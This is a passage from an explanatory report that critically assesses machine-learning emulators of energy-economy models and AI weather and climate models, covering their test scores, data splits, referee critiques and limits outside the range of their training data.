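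Shin and colleagues also see an advantage in ML-IAM always producing an answer, whereas an IAM run may fail to reach a solution. That is convenient, but an IAM sometimes fails because its assumptions can't all hold, for example when the user demands very deep emission cuts and forbids most of the technologies that could achieve them. Modellers learn from such failures. IAM teams submit completed runs to the database, so ML-IAM has had no examples of impossible scenarios and would return plausible-looking numbers if given one.

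### What an average of 0.97 can hide

The team calculated each R² by pooling all test predictions, across scenarios, regions and years. The formula is:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the true values and their average)

Squaring gives large numbers far more influence than small ones. The world emits hundreds of times as much CO₂ as a small country, so errors for the small country barely affect the score.

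An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the true emissions in four test cases are 40,000, 20,000, 100 and 50 million tonnes, and an emulator predicts 39,000, 21,000, 200 and 0. The squared errors add up to about 2 million, and the squared differences between the true values and their average add up to about 1,096 million. R² is then 1 − 2/1,096, or about 0.998, even though the predictions for the two small cases are each off by 100%. For those two cases alone, R² is −9, which is far worse than guessing their average.

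An emulator can also raise its pooled score by getting the size of each region's emissions right, even if it misses how they change over time. Suppose the world's emissions fall from 40,000 to 30,000 million tonnes and a small country's fall from 100 to 50. An emulator that repeats the old values would miss both declines and still get an R² of about 0.78. ML-IAM's score for CO₂ is much higher, at 0.981. But without the score of a simple rule on the same data, such as "no change" or "continue the current trend", it is hard to say how much of the 0.981 comes from having learned how policies alter emissions.

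Shin, Lee and colleagues don't give scores for each region, which would settle much of this. Their *Supplementary Information* provides only charts, some plotting predicted against original values for all regions together and others showing projections for the world as a whole. The published results are therefore fairly good evidence that ML-IAM is accurate for the world and its largest regions, but weak evidence that it is accurate for single countries. This matters because Shin and colleagues recommend ML-IAM partly for regions that have few IAM results of their own.

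The way the team split the data may also have raised the scores. Shin and colleagues describe the split as "at the scenario level", but they assigned each combination of model, scenario and region to training or testing. One scenario's figures for India could therefore be in the test set while its figures for China and the world were in the training set. These figures come from the same IAM run and usually share a storyline, and often a carbon price, so the test would be easier than one on an entirely new scenario.

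The description does not specify whether the team's code keeps a scenario's regions together when splitting the data. If it assigned each series independently, nearly every test series would have had others from the same scenario in the training data. The 23,365 series come from at most 3,131 scenarios, an average of at least seven per scenario. For a test series with six others from its scenario, the chance that none of them were in the 80% used for training is 0.2 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 16,000.

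Keeping whole scenarios together would improve the test, but IAM teams often submit several versions of a scenario that differ only slightly, for instance in the carbon price. A stricter test would leave out every scenario from one research project or one model family.

### The referees and the neural networks

Two anonymous referees reviewed the preprint. In January 2026, Referee 1 called it a solid contribution and recommended acceptance after minor revisions, praising the open code, the clear writing and the careful separation of historical data from projections. In February, Referee 2 found the paper relevant and interesting but had "significant reservations and doubts" about it. Shin and colleagues posted replies to both on 6 May 2026, a week before KAIST's announcement. No revised or final version seems to have appeared since, so the criticisms below apply to the January preprint.

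Referee 1 mainly objected to the comparison between the three types of machine learning. Shin and colleagues had concluded that decision trees suit IAM data better than more complex networks, but the referee thought TFT's poor result probably came from the way the team had set it up. The team tried only small versions of TFT, with internal layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and tested 20 combinations of settings, compared with 50 for XGBoost. They chose XGBoost's settings by a more thorough method, in which the program trains five times and each time predicts a different fifth of the data. They also tuned each type of program to reduce a different measure of error.

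Filling gaps with the median may have hurt the performance of both neural networks. The assumptions in a scenario are meant to fit together, and some are deliberately extreme. If a team assumed very expensive nuclear power but didn't report the cost, the networks receive the median cost instead, which contradicts the rest of the scenario. The marker for missing values identifies the number as a substitute but doesn't indicate the actual value.

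This criticism matters for the larger proposal because the climate foundation model would rely on neural networks, which would be a serious problem if they couldn't learn from IAM scenarios. TFT's score of 0.287 doesn't show that they can't, and LSTM's 0.946 is evidence that they can. The results show only that a simple, well-tuned method beat two neural networks developed with less care on about 23,000 short series full of gaps. Nobody yet knows how well a larger network would do.

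### What ML-IAM relies on

High scores don't show which inputs a program uses, so the team applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one changed it. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose an emulator's average prediction is 100 units of emissions. Including a scenario's high carbon price lowers the prediction to 80, while including only its large population raises it to 110. With both, the prediction is 84. Adding the price first therefore changes the prediction by −20, and adding it after the population changes it by 84 − 110 = −26. The Shapley value of the price is the average of these two changes, −23. The same calculation gives +7 for the population. The two values sum to −16, the whole difference between 84 and 100. With 42 inputs there are too many possible orders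 to try each one, but an efficient method gives the exact answer for decision trees.

For CO₂, XGBoost relied mostly on earlier emissions, followed by population and earlier energy use. Higher emissions five years before raised the prediction, while higher emissions ten years before lowered it. Shin and colleagues interpret this as following the trend, which is consistent with extending a straight line. If emissions were 40 ten years ago and 36 five years ago, the line continues to 2 × 36 − 40 = 32, so a higher value ten years ago lowers the result. In LSTM, which received no earlier emissions, the carbon price mattered most, followed by the costs of solar panels and hydrogen. TFT put great weight on seemingly arbitrary plant costs from ten years before, and the team attributes its low score to this.

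The most revealing result is that all three programs used whether certain technology variables were missing. Newer versions of IAMs tend to include technologies such as hydrogen and geothermal power, while older ones leave them out. A blank in the hydrogen column therefore helps indicate which IAM produced the scenario and how old that version is. The family label doesn't contain this information, since one label covers both old and new versions.

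A program can use such clues to score well on a held-out test, because the test scenarios have the same blanks. But the clues could mislead someone who wants to know, for example, how cheap hydrogen would change a scenario from an older IAM. If that person enters a hydrogen cost where the original has a blank, the prediction might change because hydrogen is cheap, or because the scenario now resembles the work of a newer IAM. Referee 1 asked whether the programs learn how the climate and economy interact or merely recognise which IAMs report which variables. SHAP can't be used to settle this, because it describes what a program does with its inputs and doesn't show what causes emissions to rise or fall. The referee found some of the team's interpretation too confident, especially for the neural networks, and suggested changing one input at a time to see the effect. Shin and colleagues propose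 describing each IAM's characteristics explicitly in future versions, which would at least remove the need for accidental clues.

### Questions outside the range of the data

ML-IAM has not had the out-of-range test that Referee 1 asked for, and its decision trees give a specific reason for concern. Each chain of questions in a tree ends in a fixed number. If the highest carbon price in training was 500 dollars, the last question about price might be whether it exceeds 450. Prices of 600 and 1,000 dollars would then lead to the same answers and the same prediction, as if raising the price above 450 dollars had no further effect. A neural network's predictions would usually keep changing beyond the training range, though not necessarily in the right direction.

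New combinations of familiar values can also cause problems. The database might contain many scenarios with expensive nuclear power and many with rapid population growth, but hardly any with both. Each value would lie within its normal range, so a user would have no warning that the program had learned from few similar scenarios.

Shin and colleagues write that ML-IAM can generate predictions for any IAM family. Referee 1 pointed out that this holds only for families in the training data. ML-IAM must be retrained before it can emulate a new IAM. Adding an input also requires retraining, because the list of 42 inputs is fixed.

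The team could use its existing data to test ML-IAM outside its training range, by training it without scenarios whose carbon price exceeds some level and then testing it on those scenarios. Testing it on scenarios that IAM teams have published since 2022 would also show how it handles newer assumptions, such as those about the cost of solar power.

### Carbon budgets and negative emissions

Many IAMs, including REMIND and MESSAGE, can start from a carbon budget (a limit on total emissions) and search for the cheapest way to stay within it. Referee 2 asked how ML-IAM treats such limits, since its inputs don't include a carbon budget. The closest substitute is the carbon price, but an IAM that starts from a budget calculates this price itself, raising it until emissions fit the budget. ML-IAM then receives as an input something the IAM calculated along with its other results. This resembles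 the coal example, though the link is looser because the same price can lead to different emissions in different IAMs.

A government with a carbon budget doesn't know in advance which price will meet it. It could try different prices in ML-IAM until the emissions add up to the budget, which would take seconds because the emulator is fast. But many price paths would meet the same budget. An IAM picks the cheapest, which ML-IAM can't do because none of its nine outputs is a cost.

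Referee 2 also noticed a large discrepancy between the original and the XGBoost projection in a chart of scenarios that keep warming below 2°C. In one case, one line appeared to level off at zero emissions while the other went below zero, which means that people remove more CO₂ from the air than they emit. The referee wasn't sure which line was which.

The two kinds of path can share a carbon budget. Over four successive periods, the world could emit 40, 20, 0 and 0 units, or 40, 30, 0 and −10, for a total of 60 either way. The second path allows higher emissions early on but depends on a large industry for removing CO₂ later, and the world may get hotter in the meantime. The two paths require very different decisions from a government, but confusing them barely lowers a pooled R², because both end close to zero compared with today's emissions. One chart doesn't show how often ML-IAM makes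 this mistake. Shin and colleagues could find out by counting how many test scenarios with negative emissions the emulator correctly projects below zero.

### Consistency, regions and uncertainty

An IAM's results have to be consistent with each other. Energy supply must match demand, and if a country stops burning coal, its emissions should fall accordingly. Referee 1 noted that Shin and colleagues hadn't checked whether ML-IAM's results satisfy such conditions, and asked for examples of failures. The team tuned XGBoost separately for each output, which gives some reason to expect failures. Earlier energy use influences the CO₂ prediction, which should keep the two roughly consistent, but the program doesn't enforce this.

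ML-IAM also predicts the world and each of ten large regions separately, so the ten results need not add up to the world total. It does not represent trade either. If Europe raised its carbon price, some steel production might move to countries without a carbon price, and their emissions would rise. A user who raised Europe's price in ML-IAM would see only the effects in Europe.

The team accepts this limitation and suggests addressing it with graph neural networks, which can represent connections between regions. It also argues that the problem is less serious because most of the data describe large regions, whose totals already reflect the trade inside them. This argument holds for the world as a whole, which has no external trade. It is much weaker for a single country or a tenth of the world, especially for predicting what happens when only that region changes its policy.

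ML-IAM gives a single number for each output, with no indication of how far off it may be. Shin and colleagues say it is fast enough to quantify uncertainty by running thousands of randomly varied inputs and measuring the spread of the results. That spread reflects uncertainty in the inputs but not the emulator's own error. If the results range from 20 to 30 units and the emulator is often wrong by 5, the true range could be 15 to 35. Referee 1 suggested established remedies, such as training several versions and comparing their outputs. Nobody has checked how well ML-IAM reproduces the differences between IAMs, either. Referee 2 asked how it handles both the spread between different IAMs and the spread among one IAM's scenarios.

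### How new and how useful it is

Shin and colleagues describe ML-IAM as the first machine-learning emulator trained on the AR6 Scenarios Database to imitate many families of IAM, and write that no earlier study had tackled prediction across diverse families. Referee 2 objected that emIAM, an emulator published in 2025, had already done so with part of the same database. emIAM relies on curves that relate emission cuts to their cost, so ML-IAM may still be the first machine-learning emulator of its kind, but the claim that no earlier study had tackled the problem is too strong. ML-IAM does cover far more families than the earlier GCAM emulator, which imitates a single IAM.

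Referee 2 was also unsure what people would do with ML-IAM. The preprint mentions searching millions of combinations for policies that meet a temperature goal and advance sustainable development. None of the nine outputs measures temperature, poverty or health, so ML-IAM would need other programs for such a search. The preprint also suggests that later versions could learn from some IAMs how COVID-19 affected the economy and apply this to others. The referee couldn't see how the present inputs would allow it, and asked for a few worked examples, including some outside the range of the training data.

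The evidence better supports a more modest use, which is filling gaps between existing scenarios. An air pollution researcher may need a global scenario with a carbon price halfway between those of two existing ones, and at present has to pick whichever is closer. ML-IAM could supply the missing scenario in a fraction of a second, and its scores on held-out data are good evidence that it can handle questions of that kind. KAIST's website for the emulator already lets visitors browse its results by scenario, region and model family.

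## Tests of other emulators of energy-economy models

ML-IAM can fill gaps between existing scenarios, but it is less useful for finding the cheapest way to stay within a carbon budget or seeing how much scenarios with the same warming can differ. Other researchers have built emulators for these questions, and their tests reveal problems that the developers of the proposed climate foundation model would also face.

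### Generating new scenarios

Ou, McJeon and Zhou, who co-wrote the Comment, had already worked on a program that generates whole scenarios. In that work, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on 1,202 scenarios from the AR6 Scenarios Database, then used the networks to produce 30,000 synthetic ones. These cover various IPCC climate categories, which group scenarios by the warming they lead to.

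The network that did best was a variational autoencoder. Like the model that Shi and colleagues trained on pictures of digits, it has an encoder, which turns each scenario into a list of numbers, and a decoder. For each number in the list, the encoder gives an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The program then draws the number at random:

z = μ + σε

Here ε is a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If μ is 1.2, σ is 0.5 and the draw is −0.4, then z is 1.0. The next draw gives a slightly different z for the same scenario, so the decoder must learn to turn nearby points into similar scenarios.

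Training reduces the error in the rebuilt scenarios together with a penalty on each number:

penalty = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is about 1.04 in this example, and it is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. Without it, the encoder could place the 1,202 scenarios far apart, and a random point in the gaps between them might decode into nonsense. The penalty pulls them into one cloud around zero. After training, the developers no longer need the encoder. They draw random points from the bell curve, and the decoder turns each point into a new scenario.

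The other two networks were generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces synthetic examples and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first adjusts until the second can no longer tell them apart reliably.

Li and colleagues found that the synthetic scenarios reproduced the original variables' distributions and correlations. They also checked that the power-sector results were physically consistent. Such a check might compare total electricity with the sum of electricity from coal, gas, wind and other sources. A scenario could pass it and still contain impossible figures for steel or farming.

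The KAIST IAM Group reports a "label transferring accuracy" of 0.98 for the variational autoencoder but does not define the measure. In other fields, label transfer usually means training a classifier on one labelled dataset and using it to label another. The team may have trained a classifier to recognise the climate category of the original scenarios and then applied it to the synthetic ones, in which case it picked the intended category 98% of the time.

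That would be useful, but it would show only that a synthetic scenario with 2°C of warming looks more like real 2°C scenarios than like 3°C ones. A classifier could still correctly label a scenario that no IAM would produce, such as a strange mixture of one 2°C scenario that relies on nuclear power and another that relies on solar panels and batteries. The 0.98 is also not comparable with ML-IAM's average R² of 0.97.

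The synthetic scenarios outnumber the originals by about 25 to 1 but contain no new information about the economy. If 70% of the original 2°C scenarios rely heavily on capturing carbon, about 70% of the synthetic ones should too. That percentage depends on which teams submitted scenarios to the database and how many each sent in, so even with thousands of synthetic scenarios, it isn't the probability that the world will need carbon capture.

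McJeon called the work a "proof-of-concept methodology". In *Exploring climate futures with deep learning*, a commentary in the same journal, Al Khourdajie (2025) likewise described the study as exploring "the potential, and limits" of the technique. The technique could help planners see many different energy systems that lead to similar warming. It is less promising as a way to overcome the shortage of training data that Ou and colleagues describe, because a model trained on synthetic scenarios would learn the generator's errors as well as those of the IAMs.

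### Imitating one model in detail

*Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model* (2024), by Holmes and colleagues, describes an emulator of a single IAM, GCAM. They trained a neural network on a large set of GCAM runs that varied assumptions about energy sources, especially wind and solar power. The network predicts 22,528 GCAM outputs across regions, sectors and years.

Researchers often design such sets of runs to include every combination of a few chosen values. Three assumptions that can each be high or low require 8 runs, and twelve require 4,096. This takes a lot of computing, but it provides pairs of runs that differ in only one assumption, so the difference between their results must come from that assumption. In a database of scenarios from many teams, any two scenarios usually differ in several assumptions.

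The emulator's median R² was 0.998 for its predictions of GCAM's outputs. Its R² for sensitivity, meaning how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the inputs, was only 0.812. An invented example shows how an emulator can predict results well and still misjudge the effect of a policy. Suppose four runs of an IAM combine fast or slow economic growth with expensive or cheap solar panels, and give these emissions in billions of tonnes:

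| Economic growth | Solar panels | IAM | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expensive | 50 | 49.5 |
| Fast | Cheap | 49 | 49.5 |
| Slow | Expensive | 30 | 29.5 |
| Slow | Cheap | 29 | 29.5 |

The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared differences between the IAM's results and their average add up to 401. R² is therefore 1 − 1/401, or 0.998. Yet the emulator predicts that cheaper solar panels have no effect, while in the IAM they cut emissions by a billion tonnes.

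Governments mostly ask about differences of this kind. A minister can subsidise solar panels but can't choose how fast the economy grows, so a program that captures the effect of growth but misses the effect of the panels doesn't help much. The real GCAM emulator is much better than the one in the example. Its score of 0.812 means it captures most of the pattern in GCAM's responses, and it could probably identify the assumptions that matter most. It would be less reliable for choosing between two policies with similar effects.

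Shin and colleagues give no sensitivity score for ML-IAM, and its high R² is not a substitute for one. They could calculate the score by changing one input between two runs of an IAM, then making the same change in ML-IAM. A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so a computer can calculate the effect of a tiny change in any of them, whereas the output of ML-IAM's decision trees changes in jumps.

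The GCAM emulator results are early and come from one set of runs, and GCAM's developers are continuing the work. The agenda for PNNL's *2026 GCAM Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a talk by Claudia Tebaldi on developing emulators and one by Brian O'Neill on applying them to uncertain food demand. Food demand would be a harder test than wind and solar power in at least one way, because it affects land and water as well as energy.

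### Fitting cost curves

The emIAM emulator, described in *emIAM v1.0* (Xiong, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025), reduces each IAM to a few curves that relate the carbon price to the resulting cut in emissions, without using a neural network. Ou, of Peking University, was one of the paper's three referees, according to the journal's review record, and so knew this approach well before writing the Comment.

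The curves are known as marginal abatement cost curves. "Abatement" means cutting emissions, and the marginal cost is the cost of cutting one more tonne. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of CO₂ and has three ways to cut:

| Measure | Possible cut | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Insulate buildings | 20 tonnes | $10 |
| Replace coal power | 30 tonnes | $50 |
| Rebuild steelworks | 20 tonnes | $200 |

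With a carbon price of $60 a tonne, companies save money by insulating buildings and replacing coal power, but it is cheaper for them to pay the $60 than to rebuild the steelworks. Emissions fall by 50%. To cut them by 70%, the government would have to raise the price to at least $200. The marginal abatement cost curve plots the price needed for each cut, and the area under it is the total cost. Cutting the first 50 tonnes costs 20 × 10 + 30 × 50 = $1,700.

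An IAM doesn't contain a simple list like this, because one measure can change the cost of another. Xiong and colleagues therefore took the carbon prices and emissions from existing IAM runs and fitted a curve to them:

f(x) = axᵇ + cxᵈ

Here f(x) is the carbon price and x is the cut as a fraction of the emissions expected under current policies. The researchers chose a, b, c and d to fit each IAM. For the WITCH IAM, the values for CO₂ are about 462, 1.89, 10.1 and 18.05. The curve gives a price of about $125 a tonne for a 50% cut, $472 for a 100% cut (net zero emissions) and $920 for a 120% cut (negative emissions). The second term adds little to the price for small cuts but rises steeply beyond 100%, as the options for further cuts start to run out.

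emIAM keeps a separate curve for each IAM, which also makes it easy to see how much the IAMs disagree. Net zero CO₂ requires a carbon price of about $70 a tonne (in 2010 dollars) on the curve for one IAM, COFFEE, and about $1,490 on the curve for another, POLES.

### Searching for the cheapest path

Xiong and colleagues connected emIAM, which provides the cost of emission cuts, to ACC2, a simple climate model that calculates average global warming from emissions. The combined program takes a set of yearly cuts in CO₂, methane and nitrous oxide, adds up their costs, and calculates the warming. It then adjusts the cuts until it finds no cheaper path that meets the temperature target.

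The search discounts future costs by 5% a year, so $265 spent in 2050 counts the same as $100 spent in 2030. If nothing else constrained emission cuts, the cheapest path would have a carbon price that rises by 5% a year. But the program limits how fast cuts can deepen, because a country can't replace all its power plants at once. For CO₂ in the REMIND IAM, the limit is 6.4 percentage points a year.

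The combined program already joins climate and economics in one calculation, which is part of what Ou and colleagues want. But although the temperature target affects how much the world cuts emissions, the warming itself doesn't change the economy. Neither emIAM nor the IAMs it emulates include climate damage or adaptation in these runs, so hotter summers don't increase the use of air conditioning, for example.

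### How well the curves work

The researchers fitted the curves for nine IAMs to scenarios from ENGAGE, a European project in which modelling teams worked to a common set of carbon budgets. They then gave emIAM the same budgets or similar temperature targets and compared its emissions with those in the original scenarios. It reproduced global CO₂ emissions fairly well for all nine IAMs. It did worse on methane and nitrous oxide, adequately matching only some IAMs, such as REMIND and WITCH. It was also less accurate for regional emissions than for global ones, which makes the lack of regional scores for ML-IAM more worrying.

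Lin's concordance coefficient, one of the measures they used, is stricter than ordinary correlation. If the true emissions in three cases are 10, 20 and 30 and an emulator predicts 20, 40 and 60, the correlation is a perfect 1, but Lin's coefficient is 0.36.

Still, this test was easier than ML-IAM's in one way, because Xiong and colleagues tested emIAM on the scenarios they had used to fit its curves. The good results for CO₂ are informative nonetheless, because a curve with four adjustable numbers can't memorise dozens of scenarios. However, the researchers removed some outliers before fitting the curves and left them out of the test too. Many of these scenarios had very tight carbon budgets and extremely high near-term carbon prices, so the scores provide little evidence of emIAM's accuracy under the most ambitious climate policies.

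emIAM also assumes that a given percentage cut requires the same carbon price in 2030 as in 2080. This works better than one might expect, because emissions under current policies grow over time in most of the IAMs. If they grow from 40 to 50 billion tonnes, a cut of 10 billion tonnes shrinks from 25% to 20% of the total and so becomes cheaper on the curve, much as new technology would make it cheaper in the IAM. But the assumption often fails in the next few decades, when existing power plants and factories make rapid cuts expensive. Those are the decades that current policies affect most directly.

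To address this, the researchers tried curves that change over time for three of the IAMs (AIM, POLES and WITCH). These curves fitted the data better, and they improved emIAM's projections when it was given the original carbon prices. But when emIAM was given only a carbon budget and had to calculate the prices, with the usual limits on the speed of cuts, the projections got slightly worse for all three IAMs.

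This happened because the original curves contained an error that partly offset another one. In AIM, for example, the carbon price peaks early, falls, and peaks again later in the century. emIAM minimizes cost over the whole century, which gives lower prices in the early decades, so even with the original curves it projected too little early action. The new curves made early cuts more expensive, which reduced early action further. The proposed foundation model would have many more connected parts, and its developers couldn't assume that improving one would improve the final answer.

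The team also applied the method to a tenth IAM, GET, which they could run themselves under eight sets of technology assumptions. In the runs without carbon capture, emissions could not fall below zero at any price. Removing nuclear power hardly changed the curve. Apart from COFFEE's unusually low prices, the eight curves from GET differed almost as much as the curves from different IAMs. Estimating how a ban on carbon capture would affect costs therefore requires a curve fitted to runs with that ban rather than a general curve for the IAM.

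### Extending the scenarios to 2150

Most IAMs stop at 2100, but some climate scientists want to know what happens later, particularly if temperatures exceed a target and then fall. In December 2025, Xiong and Tanaka used emIAM to extend IAM scenarios by fifty years in *Extending Integrated Assessment Model scenarios until 2150 using an emulation Framework*. Of the nine IAMs, they left out IMAGE and TIAM-ECN because emIAM had reproduced their projections poorly, and COFFEE because its curve for nitrous oxide fitted badly.

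They tried four methods on three scenarios from each remaining IAM. Two of the methods extend the carbon price, either by continuing its trend from the 2090s or by moving it steadily towards the price for net zero CO₂, and then calculate emissions from the curves. Both produced smooth paths, although AIM's emissions rose again after 2100 under the first method because its carbon price had been falling in the 2090s.

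The other two methods search for the cheapest way to meet a carbon budget or a 1.5°C target by 2150. For REMIND, CO₂ emissions rebounded after 2100, then fell steeply, and rose again just before 2150. Xiong and Tanaka attribute the last rise to the target date, because the calculation excludes everything after 2150 and so further cuts bring no benefit. They recommend the two price methods for extending scenarios from several IAMs in a standard way.

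The original IAM runs contain no results after 2100, so the researchers could check the extended curves only on earlier decades. The extension is a reasonable stopgap, as they present it, but it does not show that the emulator works after 2100. The method has the advantage of needing little data. Fitting emIAM to a new IAM takes at least six or seven scenarios with different levels of emission cuts, so a team that updates its model could update the emulator soon afterwards.

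### Choosing between the emulators

| Emulator | Question it can help answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario generator | What else could a scenario with this much warming look like? | Checks of physical consistency covered only the power sector |
| GCAM emulator | How would GCAM's results change with different assumptions about wind and solar power? | Less accurate for the effects of inputs than for the results themselves |
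| emIAM | What is the cheapest path to this carbon budget or temperature, given one IAM's costs? | Less accurate for methane, nitrous oxide, single regions and the next few decades |
| ML-IAM | What would this family of IAMs project under these assumptions? | No out-of-range test and no sensitivity score |

All four emulators were trained and tested on IAM results, so their scores can't reveal errors in the IAMs themselves. IAM results can differ considerably from reality even for past years. The IAM Consortium, which publishes criteria for evaluating scenarios, flags a scenario if its global gas figure for 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2025 differs from the historical value by more than 20%. The margin is wide partly because the historical data are uncertain.

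Suppose the world used 100 units of gas in 2020, an IAM gives 85, and an emulator of that IAM gives 86. The IAM would pass the check, and the emulator would do very well in any of the tests above because it is within about 1% of the IAM, even though its figure is 14% below actual use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends running the full simulation when a question falls outside an emulator's training data. That is a good way to reduce the emulator's own error, but here it would only change the answer from 86 to 85.

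## Tests of AI models of weather and climate

The physical half of the proposed climate foundation model looks easier than the economic half, because forecasters can check weather predictions within days. Aurora, the Comment's example of a foundation model, has done very well in these forecast tests, which compare predictions with what happened. But advice on climate policy depends on climate projections, which are a different task from weather forecasts. To test AI projections, researchers use emulator tests, in which they compare a fast AI model with a slower climate model, usually under emissions not included in the AI model's training data.

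### How Aurora works

Aurora has three parts, which resemble parts of the proposed design. An encoder turns weather data into a three-dimensional latent representation of the atmosphere, a processor moves this representation forward in time, and a decoder turns it back into maps of temperature, wind and other variables. The encoder accepts data with different variables, altitudes and grid sizes, so Bodnar and colleagues could train one model on many datasets.

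Aurora was first trained on more than a million hours of data, including past forecasts, climate simulations and reanalyses. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather, using a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. The task throughout was to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. This stage, called pretraining, took about two and a half weeks on 32 graphics processors. To forecast further ahead, Aurora uses its own predictions as inputs, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps.

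The team then fine-tuned the model for other tasks by training it further on smaller datasets. For air quality, they used data from CAMS, a European service that forecasts pollution with a physics-based model of the atmosphere and its chemistry. The best CAMS data covered less than five years, so the team added an older and coarser reanalysis. The pretrained model did better on every measure than a model trained from scratch on the pollution data, by 54% on average. A plausible reason is that the pretrained model had already learned how winds move, and winds carry smoke and dust.

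Aurora's adaptation to new tasks is good evidence for the kind of reuse that Ou and colleagues want from their own model. Each adaptation took a small team four to eight weeks, whereas a physics-based system usually takes years to develop. The ocean wave task required variables that Aurora had not previously been trained on, such as the height and direction of swell.

### Aurora's scores

When Bodnar and colleagues published Aurora in *Nature* in May 2025, it had beaten established forecasting systems at four tasks:

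| Task | Compared with | Share of targets on which Aurora did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality, 5 days ahead | CAMS | 74% |
| Ocean waves, 10 days ahead | The wave model of the European weather centre, ECMWF | 86% |
| Tropical cyclone tracks, 5 days ahead | Official forecasts from seven centres | 100% |
| Weather on a fine grid, 10 days ahead | ECMWF's main physics-based forecast | 92% |

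A target is one combination of things to predict, such as the temperature at a certain altitude three days ahead. The percentages therefore show how often Aurora did better or equally well, not by how much. For cyclones in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, Aurora's track errors were 6% smaller than those of the official forecasts one day ahead and 20 to 25% smaller two to five days ahead. Four days before Typhoon Doksuri struck in 2023, Aurora correctly predicted landfall in the Philippines, while the official forecast placed the storm near Taiwan. CAMS was better than Aurora at predicting ozone in the upper atmosphere and pollution near the ground twelve hours ahead.

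In the pollution and wave tests, the values treated as true came from the established systems' own reconstructions of past conditions, which combine observations with a physics-based model. Bodnar and colleagues also checked wind and temperature forecasts against measurements from more than 13,000 weather stations. Against these measurements, Aurora was more accurate than ECMWF's forecast at every lead time up to ten days, so its success doesn't come only from imitating another model.

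Aurora still needs the older systems to describe the current atmosphere, which is the starting point for each forecast. In a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report that adding datasets generally improved Aurora, but poorly matched ones could make some predictions worse. Economic data would match weather data far less closely than anything in Aurora's training set does.

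### Incomplete data and the ocean

Real data have gaps, and the proposed model would have to handle them. Wave data, for example, do not exist where sea ice covers the water, so Bodnar and colleagues had to extend Aurora to accept missing values. ESFM, the Swiss-led model introduced earlier, fills gaps in weather and climate data. Researchers can test this kind of model by hiding some real measurements and comparing them with the model's estimates.

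A climate model also needs an ocean, which warms and cools much more slowly than the air. *Data-driven global ocean model resolving atmospherically forced ocean dynamics* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced KIST-Ocean, which predicts temperature, salinity and currents in the top 600 metres. Kim and Kang work at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) in Seoul, which is separate from KAIST, and their three co-authors work at other Korean universities. The team pretrained the model on two simulations of the years 1850 to 2014, then fine-tuned it on a reanalysis of 1982 to 2013. The model moves forward five days at a time and simulates 200 days in six or seven seconds.

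KIST-Ocean doesn't predict the winds and other surface conditions that drive the ocean, so the researchers had to supply them in their tests, which covered 2014 to 2023. With the real surface conditions, its error was smaller on 86.5% of 2,480 targets than that of a "persistence" forecast, which assumes that current anomalies continue. Forecasters wouldn't know those conditions in advance, so the researchers also tested it with only the average conditions for the time of year. In that test, it predicted sea surface temperature about as well as the best physics-based seasonal models one month ahead, and its score was within their range at two months.

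The wind experiments are more informative about climate. Kim and colleagues imposed a westerly wind on the model's western Pacific. According to theory, such a wind starts a Kelvin wave, which travels quickly east along the equator and pushes the boundary between warm and cold water deeper. This can help an El Niño develop, because less cold water reaches the surface in the east. The model produced this wave and a slower Rossby wave travelling west, and an easterly wind had the opposite effect. Because the researchers changed only the wind, the result suggests that the model has learned something about cause and effect, whereas a good forecast score might come from correlations alone. They did not test whether this holds in a much warmer ocean.

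### From ten days to fifty years

By October 2026, AI models rivalled physics-based ones at forecasts from a few hours to about a month ahead, according to Beucler and colleagues. In one benchmark, models designed for daily weather often did worse after about ten days than the average for the season. FuXi-S2S, which was built for forecasts of up to six weeks, does much better. It can predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of storms that moves around the tropics, 36 days ahead, compared with 30 for ECMWF's system. But AI weather models can still do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes that have no equivalent in their training data, including the kind of heatwaves that a government planning for the 2040s needs to know about.

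A forecast of next week's weather starts from today's atmosphere, which already includes all the warming so far. A model that ignored greenhouse gases would therefore forecast it almost as well as one that included them. If the world warms by 0.02°C a year, ignoring this adds an error of about 0.0005°C to a ten-day forecast, which is too small to notice, but the error grows to 1°C over fifty years.

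Climate models also have fewer examples to learn from than weather models. Forecasters can start a new ten-day forecast every day, which gives them thousands of cases for training and hundreds more each year for testing. The widely used ERA5 reanalysis begins in 1940, so it is still too short to contain two separate fifty-year periods. During that time, CO₂, other greenhouse gases and air pollution changed together. Beucler and colleagues point out that a model trained on this single history may learn correlations that fail when, for example, countries clean up their air but keep burning gas.

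Developers usually train these models to reduce errors over a few days at most, and judge progress during training by those errors. But the version of a model with the smallest short-range error may not simulate the climate most accurately. The developers of an atmosphere model called ACE2 found this when they also ran five-year simulations during training, and they now choose between versions partly by running such simulations.

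In *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), Henn, Bretherton and colleagues compared several AI models trained on historical reanalyses. The models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures. They reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated the warming trend. The models' predictions diverged under conditions outside the historical range, such as a uniformly warmer ocean.

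At least some of those predictions must be wrong, and the good historical scores didn't indicate which. The historical test was also fairly easy, because the models were given observed sea temperatures, which already contain much of the warming they had to reproduce. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) explains that the developers left out CO₂ levels because they worried about overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in the historical data. This choice is sensible for comparing atmosphere models, but a government can't use such a model to predict the effects of its emissions.

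### Filling in between emissions scenarios

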